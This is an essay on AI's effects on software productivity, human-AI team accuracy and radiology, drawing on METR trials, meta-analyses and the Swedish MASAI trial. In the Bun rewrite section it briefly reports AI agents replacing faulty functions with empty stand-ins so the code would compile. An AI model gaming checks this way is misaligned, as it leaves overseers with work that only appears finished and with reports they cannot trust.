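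Even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by less than 10% in this model, so autocomplete had already reached the limit in 2022. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also speed up some later steps. The limit is much lower than 1.56 because the model, like Jones and Tonetti's formula, holds all other work fixed, while Amdahl's law doesn't. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five measurements.

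### Trials that timed developers

A developer can make more commits without finishing anything sooner, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, timed developers' tasks. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

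That trial tested tools that are now well over a year old. METR (2026) has since published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with AI having no effect on task time.

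METR considers the new data unreliable because the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

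Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5% instead of 20%.

The same problem affected the earlier trial to some extent. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the later data, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Its estimate rose from about 6% to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, but no correction can recover much about people who never joined. METR has since run a survey on speed and value, a method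 it calls flawed but useful.

METR's figures cover whole tasks, including understanding the problem and checking the result, so they are more comparable to the rise in releases than to the rise in commits. A speed-up of around 20% would fit the GitHub data fairly well.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the outcome using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the paper treats the results as an upper bound for the industry.

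Output per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that rise may have had causes other than AI. He et al. found a 46% gain when they compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and with their colleagues' output in the same month. The gain was only about 12% at first and grew as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave smaller, statistically uncertain effects.

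The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That may partly explain why METR's early participants, who worked on established projects, did so badly.

Reviewers had to handle the extra code. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

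| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote comments on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

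If reviewers had kept their old workload, the company could have handled only 1.5 times as many pull requests. The number of active developers also seems to have grown by about half, so output per developer would hardly have risen. The company met its target largely because it let AI and quick approvals replace careful human review.

Whether this was a good decision depends on what the reviewers would have caught. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, nor did the share of bug fixes after AI-written changes, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But these measures miss problems that appear slowly, such as code that nobody on the team understands well enough to change. Review also helps colleagues learn how the program works.

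Human review has declined in some open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. For developers who run fleets of agents, it fell below 30%. Those developers' rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so their habits explain part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly finds that most open-source pull requests that people write with AI close without explicit review.

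### More apps, but no more use

After releasing its software, a team still needs users. Demirer and colleagues studied four software marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly in Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users.

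The additional apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, developers have little reason to expect that producing apps even faster would increase app use. A new calendar app mostly competes for people who already have one.

Even the rise in releases may not be entirely due to AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) examines software packages, the ready-made components that developers build into their programs. Packages created after ChatGPT launched had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages from 2014. But the number had already reached ten in 2019, before modern AI coding tools.

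These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use. Demand may be stronger there, since many companies have long lists of internal tools and fixes they haven't had time to make. A company can also order its staff to use a new program, which an app developer can't do with its customers.

### The port of Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used a large number of AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used program he created to run JavaScript, the main language of websites. He had written Bun in the language Zig, where mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. The new version is in Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic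 owns Bun and employs him, so he isn't a neutral source.

About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy translated it, two others saw only the result and looked for errors, and another made the corrections. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through the tests that failed.

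Tests could replace much of the human checking because a translation has a clear goal. The new program should do what the old one did. Over the years, Bun's developers had written about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Each test recorded an earlier human decision about what Bun should do, and a computer could check the new version against all of those decisions within hours.

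Sumner still had plenty to do. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When he told them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He read much but not all of the code next to the original. Before accepting the result, he made sure the tests were really running.

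The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Finishing quickly also removed some work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that conventional rewrites overrun because other developers keep adding features to the old version, which must then be added to the new one. An 11-day project leaves little time for such additions.

The tests missed 19 known faults that the port introduced, since fixed. Most occurred where similar-looking code behaves differently in Zig and Rust. In one case, an internal check also updated a list. Zig always ran the check, but Rust leaves checks of this type out of the published version, so the list stopped updating and a feature broke for some users.

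Publishing the Rust version of Bun took longer than writing it. After the agents finished, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and had a program feed Bun's parsers billions of random inputs. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, but Willison (2026) found on 19 July that Bun still had no regular release in Rust, 77 days after the work began. If translating the code by hand would have taken a year, AI made that step about 33 times as fast by finishing it in 11 days. If the hand-written port had then needed the same 66 days of further work, AI had made the whole project at most 5.6 times as fast by that date.

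The steps around coding were also unusually easy for Bun. Its developers had already decided what the program should do, and it had more than 22 million downloads a month, so nobody had to find users for the new version.

### Which steps still need people

| Step | What AI already does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Suggests features and designs | Choose among them |
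| Writing code | Most of it at some companies | Set the task and the rules |
| Reviewing | Looks for errors in most changes | Study a shrinking share closely |
| Testing | Runs tests and repairs failures | Decide what counts as correct |
| Security | Searches for holes and writes repairs | Approve the repairs |
| Deployment | Little in the studies above | Decide when a version is safe to publish |
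| Adoption | Little | Find, trust and learn the product |

AI is taking over writing code, routine testing and much of code review. Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck moving towards the later steps as tools improve, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those steps. Faster review would help a company whose pull requests are waiting for approval, but it would do little for an app that nobody wants.

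A company can remove human review in a day by changing its rules, but it is harder to know whether the AI's review is good enough, especially when the same model wrote the code and may miss its own errors. Good tests make this much easier to judge, as they did for Bun. Teams that want to use more AI therefore have a reason to put more human effort into writing down what their software should do.

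A new product has no such record. Its developers can ask AI to write tests, but somebody has to know what the tests should require. Often the developers find out only after people have used the product for a while and complained.

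## When human-AI teams beat either alone

A developer who reviews AI-written code improves it only if they catch more errors than they introduce. Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many tasks, from diagnosing diseases to classifying pictures of birds. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Two summaries of the experiments

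The best evidence comes from two meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. Suppose people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If AI help raises the average to 66.4, g is 0.64.

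In October 2026, the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search 15,495 records, read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Only 171 of these results came with a test of the AI alone, so the others can show augmentation but not synergy. METR's trials with software developers also lack this test.

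| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The loss looks bigger in the update, but that doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The ranges overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the updated loss to −0.20.

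Letting agents do the work adds some uncertainty, and the researchers' own checks were small. An agent from another company's model family agreed with 90% of the decisions on which papers to consider and 83% of those on which to include, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested were probably well behind those of late 2026.

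In both analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, perhaps because those with disappointing results were less likely to be published. The true gain from AI help may therefore be somewhat smaller than the reported one. The researchers found no clear sign of this publication bias in the synergy results.

### Which teams gained

In the 2024 analysis, the team's result depended most on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

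In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The team's accuracy therefore starts at the person's own, and the AI's advice raises or lowers it. Any net improvement is synergy if the person is more accurate than the AI, but if the AI is more accurate, the advice has to raise the person's accuracy above the AI's.

The update casts some doubt on the finding that human-AI teams outperform either alone when people are stronger than the AI. With generative AI, teams beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. Where people were stronger, a team that beat people alone would also have beaten the AI alone, which is what synergy means.

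The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better when creating something (g = 0.19), though the second estimate comes from only 34 results and the true effect could well be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets the partners do different parts of the task. For example, a person might come up with the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI.

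Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but the plausible range runs from −0.42 to 0.87. In the update, experiments that divided the work did better on both comparisons. However, those experiments may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so dividing the work is promising but unproven. Having the AI explain its answers made no clear difference in the 2024 results, but was associated with larger gains over people alone in the update.

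Both analyses mix very different experiments, so their averages are weak evidence about any particular hospital or office. The 2024 analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, and teams would look best on those tasks.

### What happens when the two disagree

Suppose a person gets 80% of cases right and an AI gets 90% right, and their errors are independent, so a case that is hard for one is no harder for the other. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the AI in 18%, only the person in 8% and neither in 2%. If the person never changes an answer on which the two agree, the team's accuracy is

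$$0.72+0.18q+0.08r$$

where q is how often the person accepts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and r is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they are right. The team beats the AI if

$$0.18q+0.08r>0.18$$

A person who accepts every AI answer (q = 1, r = 0) performs exactly as well as the AI. To do better, they have to correct the AI's wrong answers more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. Someone who rejects the AI's answer in more than 44% of the cases where only the AI is right can't achieve synergy, even if they keep every right answer of their own.

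*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, q was 34% and r was 80%. The table applies these rates to the example and then to an AI that is right 99% of the time.

| Person right 80% of the time | AI right 90% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|
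| Both right | 72% | 79.2% |
| Only the AI right | 18% | 19.8% |
| Only the person right | 8% | 0.8% |
| Neither right | 2% | 0.2% |
| Team accuracy at q = 34%, r = 80% | 84.5% | 86.6% |
| Team accuracy if the person always chose correctly | 98% | 99.8% |
| q needed to beat the AI, at r = 80% | 64% | 97% |

With the 90% AI, the team gets 84.5% of cases right, which is augmentation without synergy. The 99% AI makes only a tenth as many errors, but the team improves by just two percentage points, because the person still rejects most of the advice that would have helped. To beat this AI, the person would have to satisfy

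$$0.198q+0.008r>0.198$$

There are now about 25 cases in which only the AI is right for every one in which only the person is. Unless the person can tell these cases apart extremely well, they will be right more often if they accept the AI's answer every time.

Whether the person and the AI make the same errors matters as much as how many they make. If the person in the example were wrong in every case where the 90% AI is wrong, they could not correct any of its errors, and synergy would be impossible. But if the two never erred on the same case, someone who could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed could get every case right.

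### Too little trust and too much

People can misuse AI advice by rejecting it when it is correct (under-reliance) or accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance). In the data from Berger and colleagues, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. At the measured rates, under-reliance led to wrong final answers in about 14% of all cases and over-reliance in about 3%, although over-reliance gets more attention.

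In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses after AI advice, but they also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

Telling people to trust AI more would lead them to accept more of its correct advice, but probably more of its wrong advice too. That would help if the AI were much better at the task than the person. When the two are about equally good, people gain more from learning which advice to trust, which they may find easier on tasks they do well.

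Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

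If errors were independent, the bird classifiers got the right answer in about 86% of disagreements, and the hotel reviewers in only 60%. The hotel reviewers would have been right in 69% if they had always sided with the AI. This fits the researchers' guess that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

### Seven studies of doctors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reached the same condition for synergy in a more general form in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They show that if the AI is more accurate than the people, and people change its answers only when they disagree with it, the team beats both partners exactly when people correct the AI's mistakes more often than they overrule its right answers. This is true whether or not the errors of people and AI are independent.

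They then examined seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Study | Doctors | AI | Together | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
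| Inflamed patches in the bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Synergy occurred in the last three studies, the only ones in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI. Doctors used the advice in much the same way in the bleeding and colitis studies, but achieved synergy only with colitis, mainly because they were already more accurate than the AI there and small improvements were enough.

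Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest that doctors in the four studies without synergy trusted the AI too little. The doctors kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their results suffered because they rejected most of the AI's correct answers, so encouraging more scepticism would probably have made those results worse.

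Some of the gains may have little to do with the AI's advice. In the colitis study, about half of the improvement over doctors alone came from cases where the doctor and the AI initially agreed. Doctors sometimes changed a wrong answer that the AI had supported, perhaps because they looked at the case again.

The two studies that used real AI systems had the largest gains over the better partner alone, while the other five simulated the AI. Doctors accepted 77% and 81% of the useful corrections from the real systems, but no more than 41% from the simulated ones. Experiments with simulated AI may therefore underestimate what teams can do, but two studies are limited evidence, and the one on spinal fractures used only 12 images.

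### Combining answers without giving advice

If people struggle to judge AI advice, one solution is to combine their answers with the AI's without showing them the advice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models and used a computer program to combine the doctors' and models' answers.

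Each doctor and each model produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The program gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. It then gave more weight to doctors and models that had done better on other cases. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then heart failure, while a model lists a blood clot and then pneumonia. With equal weights, pneumonia wins with 1.5 points.

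Adding one doctor improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were better than the average doctor. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, a doctor included it in 30–38% of cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Wrong answers are spread across thousands of possible diagnoses while correct answers match, which makes this kind of task more favourable to teams than a yes-or-no question.

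Adding a doctor's answer helped the best model least. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones would probably gain less. The medical platform's editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues consider their results an upper limit on the benefit in real clinics.

Berger and colleagues tested a simpler method on their ten datasets. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right, twice as often as people who received its advice. They rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who received its advice, but there were fewer cases where the AI was wrong.

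If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, a tie-breaker who is also right 80% of the time would raise accuracy to 92.8%, better than either the person or the AI alone. With the AI that is right 99% of the time, the team's accuracy would be 95.7%, so the AI would do better alone. Real cases are less favourable because people tend to find the same cases hard. A rough calculation from the average rates in the ten datasets puts the tie-breaking team at about 77%, the same as the AI alone. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the researchers simulated it from recorded answers instead of trying it in a workplace.

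Human-AI teams can also beat either alone when a person makes the final decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after a language model revised a conventional algorithm's recommendation. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm. The comparison covers only three patterns of demand and doesn't show how people would perform without the algorithm.

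### How the team advantage ended in chess

Human-computer teams once had a clear advantage in chess, but later lost it. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov then introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a chess program but choose the moves themselves.

For some years, a good player with a program could beat the best computers. In 2005, the German correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew another against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, in a months-long match. The same year, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in each position.

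Chess programs kept improving much faster than human players. The last major match between a champion and a computer took place in 2006, and programs on phones now beat the strongest players. Someone who overrules such a program is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. Top correspondence players are still allowed to use programs, but nearly all their games now end in draws, which leaves a person little chance to add anything. Contests between human-program teams and programs alone became rare, so we don't know exactly when the teams lost their advantage.

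As with the 99% AI, chess programs improved until there were almost no cases where only the person was right. A team can keep its advantage longer where the person has information the AI lacks. A chess program has the full position, but a diagnostic model may have no record that a patient has stopped taking her tablets.

### Why people can still become more valuable

Nearly all these experiments put a person and an AI on the same task, but a job usually contains several.

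Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes diagnosing each patient and 15 minutes treating them, and the clinic gets an AI that diagnoses correctly 99% of the time. With the habits measured above, the doctor and the AI together would be right in only 86.6% of cases, so the clinic does better to let the AI diagnose and the doctor treat. The doctor can then treat four patients an hour instead of two, which is economic complementarity even though there is no synergy in diagnosis.

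As AI improves at a task, a human-AI team tends to lose its advantage over the AI alone because the person has fewer errors to catch. Until then, somebody has to check the AI's work, and output can't grow faster than the checking. Once the advantage is gone, removing the person makes the work both faster and better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier experiments, but adds that people can still contribute usefully if the collaboration is carefully designed.

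In one such design, the AI refers only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the 90% accurate AI marks ten cases in every hundred as doubtful, and six of its ten errors are among them. If the person gets eight of those ten cases right, the team makes six errors in total and is right 94% of the time. A person who needs five minutes per case could then oversee 120 cases an hour instead of 12. A better AI would refer fewer cases, so the same person could oversee more. The method depends on the AI flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong.

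Laws and liability may keep people involved anyway. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for human oversight of high-risk uses. If that means a person decides every case, improvements in the AI will reach patients or customers slowly, as in the table above. Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. A person who adds a few harmless errors may be worth having if they catch the rare AI error that would kill a patient.

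Economic complementarity can grow while synergy shrinks. If the AI's diagnoses become cheaper and more reliable, more patients will come for treatment, and the doctor's time will become scarcer. The clinic's growth will then depend on how many doctors it has, until machines can treat patients too.

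## Radiology, where AI reads scans and doctors remain

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that "it might be 10 years".

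Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction has partly come true, since AI now reads some kinds of scan better than most radiologists, but hospitals still want radiologists. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that time, so the real increase was closer to 10%. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, about one for every five practising radiologists. Some may be duplicates, and only 1,470 had been open for more than 60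 days. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Britain is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the country has 32% fewer consultants than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. The College represents radiologists, and its estimate is of need rather than job openings. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, but hospitals also spent £362 million on outside companies, extra shifts and temporary staff to get scans read, so there was demand for more work than their regular staff could do in normal hours.

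### Giving radiologists the AI's opinion

In the experiments described above, doctors often rejected correct AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists do the same. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Each radiologist worked in several setups, in random order: with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. The AI estimated how likely each chest condition was from the X-ray alone. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

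The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it had an 85% chance of rating the patient with the condition as more likely to have it. An ideal combination of its judgement and a radiologist's would have raised that chance to 88%.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions and took 4% longer, but were no more accurate on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

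Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't be made worse off on average by extra information, so the radiologists must have combined it badly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they did it:

$$\ln O_{\text{final}}=0.26\,\ln L_{\text{AI}}+0.88\,\ln O_{\text{own}}$$

O is the odds of the condition, the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. L is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the condition than to patients without it. A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and include in L only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows.

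Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction is three times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. If the prediction is based on evidence the radiologist hasn't considered, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 43%. If it is based only on a shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist has already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20%. The formula gives 28% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

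Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, they calculated how the best division depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in only about half of cases, mostly without AI help.

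The AI in the experiment was an academic model from 2019, and the radiologists had only brief training with it. Doctors may respond differently with more practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system that introduced AI for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. The drop shows that they came to trust the AI more, but not necessarily that their judgement improved.

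### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, a breast X-ray that checks for cancer in women without symptoms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The table combines the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) with the detection rates in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

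| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support and had 44.2% less reading to do. If that workload is measured in readings, about 12% of scans went to two readers and the rest went to one. This design can cut reading by at most 50% compared with having two radiologists read every scan, because one radiologist still reads each scan.

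The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose between screenings, and found that it did not. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes the 12% reduction to AI, but the reduction could be due to chance.

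AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm. The higher share of cancers found doesn't show how many were harmless, because finding harmless cancers raises it too. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. Later screening rounds should give better evidence, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers left to find.

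### Why sorting the scans worked

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI could help only if the radiologist gave its prediction the right weight. In MASAI, the AI saved time because its score decided how many radiologists read each scan, so they would have done less reading even if they had ignored the AI completely.

Sorting also suits screening because cancer is rare and the AI gives most cancers its highest score, 10. In a separate set of mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave that score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version did no better on interval cancers.

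The extra cancers found in MASAI are harder to explain, because its radiologists also saw the AI's marks. In a Korean study with one reader per scan, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support and did not call back significantly more women. Showing radiologists the AI's opinion can therefore work well for mammograms, even though it failed for chest X-rays, and the marks may account for much of the rise in detection in Sweden. The time saved there came from using the AI's sorting to remove second readings, so a programme with only one reader per scan could not save time this way.

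Earlier software for marking mammograms had disappointed. By 2010, American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies, in which doctors remove tissue for testing, but didn't find more cancer. In a small trial in 2004, specialists who used such software found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68%. Many who used it seem to have taken a lack of marks to mean the scan was clear.

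### What keeps a doctor in the job

Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices the FDA has approved (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). Most of the radiology devices look for a single finding in one kind of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. A radiologist would have to run dozens of models to cover one day's work, and the models could still miss a problem nobody had thought to look for.

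Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model developed elsewhere. Scanners, patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers often choose clear images for training. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Of the models approved in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

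Regulation and insurance also keep doctors reading scans. The FDA approves most radiology software as an aid to a doctor, who must read the scan and sign the report. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients. Hospitals would save little on pay by taking that risk. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article, puts radiologists' salaries at less than 1% of hospital operating costs. A hospital that can't find enough radiologists has a better reason to take the risk, because AI would let it read more scans.

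Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and carry out procedures such as guiding a needle to a tumour. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all the interpretation, the same staff could do at most 1.56 times as much work.

But radiologists vary widely around this average. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of American radiologists did no image-guided procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008. Some work from home and do little except read scans. If reading takes 90% of a radiologist's time, automating it could let them do at most ten times as much work, so their other duties give them much less protection.

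### More scans, or little use of AI

A popular explanation for the continued demand for radiologists is that doctors order more scans when reading them costs less. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch, according to Mousa.

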